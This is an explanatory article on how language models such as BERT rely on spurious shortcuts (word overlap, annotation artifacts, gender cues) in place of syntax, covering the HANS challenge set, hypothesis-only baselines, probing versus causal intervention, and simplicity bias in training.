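# Spurious shortcuts in language models: reliance on social bias and word patterns in place of syntax

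## What a shortcut is, and what it means for a model to rely on one

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words around them. It can reach right answers through a shortcut, which is a feature of the text that merely tends to accompany those answers. For example, "The lawyer called the judge" does not follow from "The judge called the lawyer", because the grammar reverses who called whom. A model that only checks for matching words would wrongly conclude that it does follow, since both sentences contain the same words.

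The two rules agree on many other pairs. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", and word-matching also gives that answer, so a test made only of such pairs could not distinguish the two rules. In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on both kinds of pair. BERT scored well on a standard NLI test but got 0% on pairs like the one about the judge and the lawyer.

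### Inside a language model

Engineers first pretrain a language model to predict hidden or upcoming words across a very large collection of text. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to make the right words more likely. Engineers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of crowdsourced sentence pairs, each with its correct label.

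A model turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector using the other words. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per word. Training determines these numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

Syntax is the structure of a sentence, which the word-matching rule ignores. Linguists describe syntax at several levels. Each word has a part of speech, such as noun for "judge" and verb for "called". Words also depend on one another. In the opening example, "judge" depends on "called" as its subject, and "lawyer" depends on "called" as its object. Neighbouring words also group into phrases, such as "the judge".

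### Cues, shortcuts and social bias

MNLI's training examples favor the word-matching rule. Among pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 in which the second sentence follows from the first and 261 in which it does not. A model that always answered "yes" to such pairs would be right about 89% of the time. This link between shared words and the answer "yes" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. The shared words are the cue, and the rule of answering "yes" based on them is a shortcut.

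Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on new examples that resemble the training data but badly on examples that differ from it systematically, a difference known as distribution shift. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fitted every training picture, so only a person with a purpose in mind could say that shape was the intended one.

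Whether a model's output shows social bias also depends on the purpose of the task. Social bias here means a change in the output caused by a person's gender, race or similar trait when the task gives no reason for it. A model that links "she" to Mary rather than John is using gender properly. If it links "she" to the nurse in a sentence whose grammar points to the surgeon, it is following a stereotype.

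### Encoded, correlated, used

When people say that a model "has learned" gender or grammar, they may mean any of three things. The property may be encoded, so that someone can read it from the model's representations. It may be correlated with the outputs, so that they differ on average between texts that have the property and texts that lack it. Or the model may use the property, which means that changing it while holding everything else fixed changes the output. A property can be both encoded and correlated with the outputs without the model using it.

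Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a model encodes a property. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction, and f_l(x) is the representation of x at layer l. A probe is a second, much smaller classifier g that takes f_l(x) and predicts some property z, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers train g after f is complete, without using f's predictions. If g does well, z is recoverable from layer l, but the later layers of f may or may not use z. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' representations.

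There is a lot of evidence that language models encode syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, analyses 147 studies that use probes and finds that they detect syntactic information at comparable rates across different kinds of grammatical phenomena. It is much less clear what this encoding implies about how models behave. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the dependencies between words from 32 models, then compared the probes' accuracy with each model's score on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable English and the other is not. None of their three kinds of syntactic probe significantly predicted the overall score. Two did predict how well models matched words like "himself" to their antecedents, but the team distrusted even that result because a control probe trained on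 word meanings also tracked scores on one of BLiMP's grammar tests. The study did not intervene on the models, so it cannot establish what information they use, but it gives reason to doubt that a model handles syntax well just because a probe can accurately recover syntax from it.

Results also depend on which part of a model researchers examine. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with their passives ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and their reversals ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models studied, the original's representation was closer to that of the reversal than to that of the passive, even though only the passive keeps the meaning. Human raters judged the passive to be more similar. But some of BERT's attention heads, the components that set how much each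 word's representation takes from other words, did distinguish the original's assignment of roles from the reversal's, so the similarity result alone does not show that BERT missed who did what.

Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one thing in the input or inside the model. The altered text or representation is called a counterfactual, and it should differ from the original only in the chosen property. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. They gave a model the words "Paris is part of", subtracted a direction standing for "part of France" from the representation of "Paris", added one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now rated Germany above France.

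They did the same with categories of organisms. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, they could read the right category 90% of the time and use the directions they had found to redirect the model's answer 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, a larger model from Alibaba, the figures were 80% and 12%. Either Qwen3 makes little use of the category information, or it uses it in a form that the method did not locate.

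### Names and averages: a worked example

Numbers make the gap between correlation and use easier to see. Imagine a classifier that scores the sadness of a text from 0 to 1, and 200 texts, half of them about people with female names and half about people with male names. In this invented collection, 70 of the texts with female names describe a sad event and 30 a happy one. Among the texts with male names the proportions are reversed. The classifier responds strongly to the event and hardly at all to the name:

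| | Female name | Male name |
|---|---|---|
| Sad event | 0.91 (70 texts) | 0.90 (30 texts) |
| Happy event | 0.11 (30 texts) | 0.10 (70 texts) |
| Average score | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The average scores for texts with female and male names differ by 0.33, but swapping only the name in each text changes the score by 0.01. The other 0.32 comes from the events, because the collection pairs female names with sad stories. The event is a confounder because it is correlated with the name and also affects the score. Someone who compares only the averages may well conclude that the classifier treats women as sadder than men.

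The do-notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl keeps the two quantities apart. With E for an average:

E[score | female] − E[score | male] = 0.67 − 0.34 = 0.33

E[score | do(female)] − E[score | do(male)] = 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01

The upright bar without "do" means "among the texts that happen to have this kind of name". With "do", someone gives all 200 texts a female name and takes the average, then gives them all a male name and takes it again. Half of the texts are sad in both cases, so the events cancel out. This second difference is the causal effect of the name on the classifier. It equals the first when nothing confounds the name with the rest of the text, but in ordinary writing something usually does. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a liberal commentator writing about a conservative politician. The politician affects the choice of adjectives and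 much else in the article, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives partly compares politicians.

Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose a female name adds 0.08 to the score instead of 0.01, and 45 of the 100 texts with female names are sad, compared with 55 of the 100 with male names. Both groups then average 0.54. Comparing the averages would reveal no effect, even though changing the gender of the name in any text changes its score by 0.08.

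Swapping only the gender in a prompt has changed models' answers in some tests and not in others. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used hedges, tag questions, "we" and expressive adjectives, which earlier studies associate with women's writing; the other left them out. Across four models, including GPT-4 itself, the first style tended to draw plainer and less formal replies, most clearly for emails and job applications. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no such effect, even though the models encoded the name's gender in the same region of their representations as the style. By contrast, *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) reports that models often changed which decision they supported when only the genders of the people in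 a dilemma were swapped. The models frequently labelled gender as having no influence in these cases, which is a reason to measure the effect rather than ask the model about it.

A name is only one of the things in a text that can convey gender. Feder and colleagues similarly note that a classifier could probably still tell which politician an article is about if the name were deleted. Swapping a name therefore measures only the effect of the name. Measuring the causal effect of gender as a concept would require changing everything in the text that conveys gender and nothing else. This is hard to do by editing words, so some researchers edit representations instead.

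### Where the claim comes from

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, wrote that earlier studies had often found standard models learning undesirable causal relationships, either "encoding unwanted biases" or failing to base their answers on syntax. They cite CausaLM, a method for estimating how much a concept such as gender affects a classifier, and *Amnesic Probing*, in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT's representations to see whether its word predictions suffered.

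The sentence makes two claims, and neither supports the other. A model could parse every sentence correctly and still rate women as less competent, or ignore word order and treat men and women alike. The wording also shifts between encoding a bias, which a probe can detect, and a causal relationship between gender and output, which requires an intervention to establish.

The claims about bias and syntax also need different kinds of evidence. A well-controlled swap that changes the output can show that bias has an effect where it should have none. It is harder to show that syntax lacks an effect it should have, because a failed intervention is weaker evidence of absence. Tucker and colleagues give an example of how such a test can produce a false negative. Suppose a representation encodes the same grammatical information twice, and a probe has learned to use one copy while the model's later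 layers use the other. If a researcher uses the probe to edit the grammar, the edit changes only the copy that the later layers don't use. The output stays the same, so the model appears not to use syntax even though it does.

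## Why learning from text produces shortcuts

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how poorly its predictions fit the training data. The loss depends only on the predictions, not on how the model reached them. Two rules that give the same answers on every training example therefore have the same loss, as the location and shape rules did in the example of the stars and moons. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) likewise argues that in next-word prediction, a rule that follows correlations and a rule that follows causes produce identical gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model. This is exactly true only while both rules make the same predictions, but in most datasets the cue sometimes fails, which gives the intended rule a small advantage.

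### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Imagine 1,000 training examples with two equally common labels. The intended rule is always right, and a cue agrees with the label in 950 cases. A model that follows only the cue does almost as well as the intended rule in training, but not on other data:

| | Following only the cue | Following the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (cue agrees in 95% of cases) | 95% correct | 100% correct |
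| Data where the cue is uninformative | 50% correct | 100% correct |
| Data where the cue is reversed | 5% correct | 100% correct |

Only 50 training examples distinguish the two rules. A model could follow the cue and memorize those 50 exceptions. It would then get every training example right but only 95% of new examples of the same kind.

The usual loss for one example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that knows nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit per example. A model that trusts the cue with 95% confidence has an average loss of

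−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The cue alone therefore removes about 71% of the loss. Learning it also weakens the push toward the intended rule, because that push is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the correct label. This gap averages 0.5 at the start and 0.095 once the model follows the cue. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same pattern in language modeling, where the loss drops as soon as a model recognizes a familiar phrase, even if it has learned nothing about the meaning.

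### Why the simpler rule tends to come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, you could describe a rule and then add corrections where the rule predicts badly. The best rule is the one that minimizes the total:

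bits to describe the rule + N × average bits of correction per example.

Suppose the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the cue in the example above, but saves 0.29 bits per example. The rule then gives the shorter total description after about 7,000 examples. If the cue were right 99% of the time, the rule would save only 0.08 bits per example and would need about 25,000 examples. If the cue were always right, the rule would save nothing, and the cue would give the shorter description however much data there was.

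To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, in images where the digit's color also tended to match the answer. Networks relied on color when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. Across all their experiments, the amount of data at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amount. More data did not always help, because when the images also contained small pixel patterns that were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks switched from shape to the patterns once they had enough data.

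Those experiments used images, and the theory assumes a learner that always finds the optimal rule. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-4, may not find it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers on strings of bits, where the answer depended on whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd number of ones. No single bit predicts the answer. Transformers coped better with unreliable features than a simpler type of network did, but had more trouble learning complex features, even when these were highly predictive and data was plentiful. With a fixed number of training steps, adding new examples sometimes lowered accuracy because it slowed learning. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) likewise used transformers' preference for simple functions to make them settle on a wrong solution when the input bits contained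 random errors.

Language models themselves also first match how often words and short word sequences occur, and fit more complex structure later, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how models change during training, cites a 2025 finding by Chang and Bergen that language models develop a component early in training that predicts each word from the one before it. Another possible explanation for this order, also from *Position*, is that simple patterns are just more frequent in the data. If so, a model should learn a common grammatical construction early even if it is complex.

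### Does every word that predicts a label count as an artifact?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that any correlation between a single feature, such as the presence of a particular word, and the label is an artifact, at least when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. An artifact is a pattern that comes from how people collected the data. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. "Amazing" usually signals a positive movie review, but a competent reader knows it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so reads the whole sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews.

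Their test for artifacts compares the share of examples with a given label, among those that contain the word, with the share expected if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the expected share and n is the number of examples that contain the word. If a word appears in 1,000 examples and 55% of them are positive when 50% is expected, then z = 0.05/0.0158 ≈ 3.2. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in 1,000 tries. The same 55% gives z = 1 with 100 examples and z = 10 with 10,000, so collecting more data in the same way reveals more artifacts.

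A mild bias in how people create a dataset is enough to correlate a word with a label. Suppose examples containing the word are initially half positive and half negative, but people discard each negative one with probability r. The share of positive examples among those they keep is then 1/(2 − r), which is about 55% when r is 0.18.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of NLI pairs. They tested 28,000 words at once, so they set a much stricter threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A very large number still passed, including ordinary words such as "for" and "there". They then gave single words to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words with the highest z raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so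 the effect in full sentences could differ.

Data for learning grammar also contains artifacts. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" attaches to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues found that in a standard collection of parsed English sentences, many combinations of verb and preposition predict the right attachment by themselves, so a model could often choose correctly without considering the other words. But some of these correlations reflect the rules of English. A phrase starting with "of" almost never attaches to "have", and the team agrees that this is not an artifact. Their statistic cannot distinguish such rules from accidents of data collection.

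### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show why. Each sentence names a dish and then gives an opinion of it, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". A number α, between −1 and 1, sets how often each dish goes with each sentiment:

- pizza and positive, or sushi and negative: probability (1 + α)/4 each
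- pizza and negative, or sushi and positive: probability (1 − α)/4 each

If α is 0.9, 95% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 95% of those about sushi are negative. The dish is then a cue like the one in the table above, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a sentence is positive. On a website whose reviewers have different tastes, α could be 0, which makes the dish uninformative, or −0.9, which reverses the correlation.

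The toy grammar can also hide words that matter. Suppose that these four combinations are equally common:

| | "was" | "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | positive | negative |
| "disappointing" | negative | positive |

Each of the four words appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, so none correlates with sentiment and Gardner's test flags none of them. But changing either word in a sentence reverses the sentiment. Like the answer in Paren's task, the sentiment depends on the combination.

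Real text almost never has this balance, since people don't negate half of their adjectives. Nearly every word therefore correlates with some label, and Eisenstein concludes that we can identify the correlations that threaten a model's reliability only by using knowledge of the task. The link between "pizza" and praise is a threat because tastes vary between groups of reviewers. The link between "delicious" and praise is much safer because the word's meaning rarely changes. Gardner's test is still useful for finding words that a model could exploit, but it cannot show which of them are harmful.

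### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Negation words are a difficult case, because a model should use them but should not rely on them alone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such features from irrelevant ones with two probabilities. In their notation, Y(X = x) is the label that a text would have if someone set feature X to x and left the rest alone:

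- Probability of necessity: P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y). In a text that has the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change if someone replaces the feature?
- Probability of sufficiency: P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y). In a text that has neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

A word's necessity and sufficiency scores are both averages over many texts. The director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" scores low on both, so it is irrelevant to the sentiment. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. Deleting "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to another sentence doesn't always create one.

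Like "not", shared words are a relevant feature. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it does not imply "The teacher paid the judge". A good model should notice the shared words and also check the grammar. When a task gives no reason to consider a person's gender, gender is an irrelevant feature, like the director's name.

Researchers can test for social bias by changing the gender in a text and checking that the output stays the same. But to test whether a model relies only on shared words, they must keep the words and change the grammar, which can make the sentences harder in other ways. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, on MNLI. On sentence pairs that share many words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, it got 94% right when the pairs came from MNLI but only 56% when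 they came from the test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen. That test set uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, including passives and adverbs such as "probably", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than a word-matching shortcut.

### How the direction of causation changes what training should require

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a model to ignore an irrelevant feature. Let Z be something that should not matter, such as a person's gender, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Researchers rarely have both versions of a text, so the paper works out what invariance implies for ordinary data. These implications depend on whether the label causes the text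 or the text causes the label.

In MNLI the label causes the text, because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. An invariant model's outputs must then be independent of Z among texts with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The comparison must be within labels because the groups can differ in how often each label occurs. In the previous section's invented collection, 70% of texts with female names and 30% of those with male names were sad. If the writers started from the event, a classifier that detects sadness perfectly and ignores names will still give the two groups different average scores, and forcing the averages to match would make it less accurate.

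When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. Suppose that book reviews are warmer than other reviews and that book buyers click "helpful" more readily. Warm reviews then get more votes even if warmth itself has no effect on voting. In this case an invariant model must give warm and cold reviews the same distribution of scores overall, written f(X) ⊥ Z. Comparing only the reviews voted helpful would be misleading, because the warm ones got some of their votes from more generous readers, while the cold ones got theirs for their content. A model that judges only content should therefore rate the cold ones in that group higher.

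If the spurious link exists only because of which examples the collectors kept, the right comparison is again within labels. Fairness researchers call the within-label condition equalized odds and the overall condition demographic parity, and the two usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues show that invariance can imply either one, depending on how the data arose, but they leave open whether that should settle the ethical choice between them.

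A model can meet the right condition without being invariant, so the team also ran experiments. They fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews in which tone agreed with helpfulness only 30% of the time. On test data with 80% agreement, BERT's accuracy fell below chance, much as in the last row of the table above. Penalizing violations of the right condition made the model more robust. In a task where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in tone.

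The within-label condition also suits negation in MNLI, where full invariance would be a mistake. A perfect model satisfies the condition because its output always equals the label, but it still changes its answer when deleting a "not" changes the correct label.

### Word counts and factual answers

Pretraining has no labels of this kind, but the text still contains patterns that a model can exploit. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) studied how models fill the blank in sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". A model might ignore the word "born" and answer "Chicago" because its training text mentions Obama with Chicago more often than with any other place.

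The direct test is to retrain the model on text with different counts, which was too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a diagram of what influences what, and used it to estimate the effect from existing data with a standard formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

They compared cases with the same value of the confounder Z, then averaged over the values of Z. For each subject, they compared the answer that appears with it most often in the training text to the second most frequent one. They included sentences for which the frequent answer is probably wrong. In one example, a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

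In the smaller version of BERT, being the word that appeared most often with the subject in the training text made an answer an estimated 18.5 percentage points more likely. Being the word that appeared most often with the sentence pattern, such as "was born in", added 12.4 points, while the presence of the exact sentence in the training text added only 3.0. How often an answer appeared with the subject had almost no effect in an untrained BERT or in a simulated model that always gave the right answer. This effect also varied by model and topic. It was only 5.8 points in a version of RoBERTa trained for the study. Across 25 versions of BERT, it averaged 58 points for questions about capitals and almost nothing for questions about occupations.

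These estimates assume that the diagram includes every confounder, which nobody can verify. More recent work has changed the training text directly. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents relevant to a fact generally helped models learn it, and removing them generally hindered learning. This supports the idea that exposure in training affects what a model answers, but does not show that a model ignores the rest of the sentence. Elazar's method requires access to the training text, so outsiders cannot apply it to models whose developers keep that text private.

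### One source for social bias and spurious cues

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace both social bias and reliance on spurious cues to the statistics of the training text. They argue that understanding a language model should start with the problem it was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. If most nurses in that text are women, "she" is a good guess for a pronoun that refers to a nurse when nothing else in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender. The guess becomes social bias when someone uses the model for a task where gender should not matter. Similarly, a word that often appears with a label helps predict that label only while the two keep occurring together in the data.

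The paper bases its case for this common source on earlier studies. In one, models that saw a few sentences labelled by sentiment tended to give a new sentence the most common label among the examples. The paper's own experiments test a broader prediction, that the probability of a piece of text should affect a model's accuracy even in tasks where that probability is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the steps were the same.

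Training a model to reason before it answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It made fewer errors than earlier models, but it was still more accurate on likely text than on unlikely text, and it needed less reasoning for likely text.

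## Test sentences that separate word overlap from grammar

A challenge set is a collection of test examples on which a suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In the pair about the judge and the lawyer, for example, the words match but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Ordinary test sets contain few such examples because they come from the same source as the training data.

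A challenge set also needs pairs in which the second sentence does follow from the first, or a model could get a perfect score by always answering "no". If the set has equal numbers of both kinds, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% overall, with 100% on one half and 0% on the other, so the two halves should be examined separately.

### The three heuristics in HANS

BERT's failures in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* come from a challenge set that McCoy and colleagues named HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

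| Heuristic | Answer "yes" if the second sentence... | Example where "yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken string of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

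Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. The constituent heuristic requires some grammar, because a model has to identify "the artist slept" as a clause, but the model still ignores the "if" that leaves open whether the artist slept.

MNLI's training pairs favor the subsequence and constituent heuristics as well as the overlap heuristic. The subsequence heuristic is supported by 1,274 pairs and contradicted by 72, and the constituent heuristic is supported by 1,004 and contradicted by 58. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation instead of grammar, which leaves only 128 pairs as evidence against the overlap heuristic.

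The HANS team wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. The team filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, or 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject "The lawyer called the judge" just because it sounds odd. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the test needs. HANS has two labels, so an answer of either "contradiction" or "neither" counts as "no".

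McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention has no access to word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives each sentence with its grammatical structure already marked. All four scored between 93% and 100% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics are right. Where the heuristics are wrong, they nearly always failed:

| Model | MNLI test set | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
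|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT averages about 55% across HANS, barely better than always answering "yes". Missing grammatical information cannot explain SPINN's errors. SPINN did somewhat better than the other two older models, which suggests that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, but it still answered "yes" to most pairs where the correct answer was "no".

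People also find these sentences harder than MNLI's. The 95 crowd workers who passed simple control questions averaged 76% accuracy, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well when the answer was "yes" (75%) and when it was "no" (77%), so their mistakes do not seem to come from word-matching.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Those results came from a single fine-tuning run per model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top.

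On ordinary MNLI examples the copies were almost interchangeable. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. On the HANS pairs where the overlap heuristic is wrong, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. The spread was even larger for some constructions:

| Construction ("no" is correct) | Lowest | Average | Highest |
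|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" after the subject | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The best copies, with a score of 55%, distinguished between valid and invalid pairs, though not reliably. A model that guessed would also get only about half of the "yes" pairs right, whereas every copy got at least 93% of those right for the overlap heuristic.

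BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the original test was thus partly bad luck, but chance does not explain everything, since all 100 copies failed on passives and none got more than 14% on the subsequence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many places that fit the data about equally well, and that small chance differences decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up paper, reports that later work found the copies that did better and worse on the overlap pairs in separate regions of low loss. Someone who trains a copy cannot tell from an ordinary test score which kind it is.

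### Right answers from half of the input

Another way to detect shortcuts is to remove information that the task requires. In NLI, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" follows from a premise they haven't seen, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

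Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets. On six of the datasets, the classifiers were more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Their accuracy was 69% on SNLI, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, and about 55% on MNLI, compared with 35%.

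Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got similar results with a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words, and traced them to how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. To find the cues they left, the team compared how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

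PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))]

For false hypotheses, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true ones, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For hypotheses that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They gave a premise about two dogs running through a field, with sample answers that mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

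Models that see both sentences may not use the cues in the data. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 73% on the hard part. On MNLI the figures were 88% and 64%. Reliance on the cues would produce this gap, but examples with obvious wording may also be easier for a model that compares the sentences properly.

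Removing the easy examples may not solve the problem. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels. Replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by large language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data worked much better on another model's data than on SNLI, so the models may share patterns of their own.

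Overlap cues also persist in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, reports the results of guessing labels from the proportion of shared words alone. This scored 57% F1 (a measure similar to accuracy) on the unfiltered data and 40% on a version filtered to make it harder.

### Shuffled words

Researchers can also remove syntax by shuffling the words. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI test pair, moving every word from its original position. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa-large correctly labeled at least one shuffled version. Its accuracy on the unshuffled pairs was 90.6%.

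That figure is less striking than it sounds, because with three labels and 100 attempts, random guessing would be right at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically 1. A better measure is the share of shuffled versions that still get the correct label, which averaged 71% among pairs that RoBERTa had originally labelled correctly. Guessing would give 33%, and a model that ignored word order completely would give 100%. RoBERTa was also confident in these answers, though a model should not be confident about scrambled sentences.

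Two NLI experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The team had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. RoBERTa could also learn to detect the shuffling. After the team fine-tuned it to be uncertain about shuffled pairs, the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98% to 33%, and accuracy on normal pairs did not drop.

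Whether models use word order depends on the task. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had answered correctly and shuffled one sentence in each. Each of the six tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. In five tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed correct. In the sixth, which asked whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%, and the models correctly labeled most of the shuffled sentences "unacceptable".

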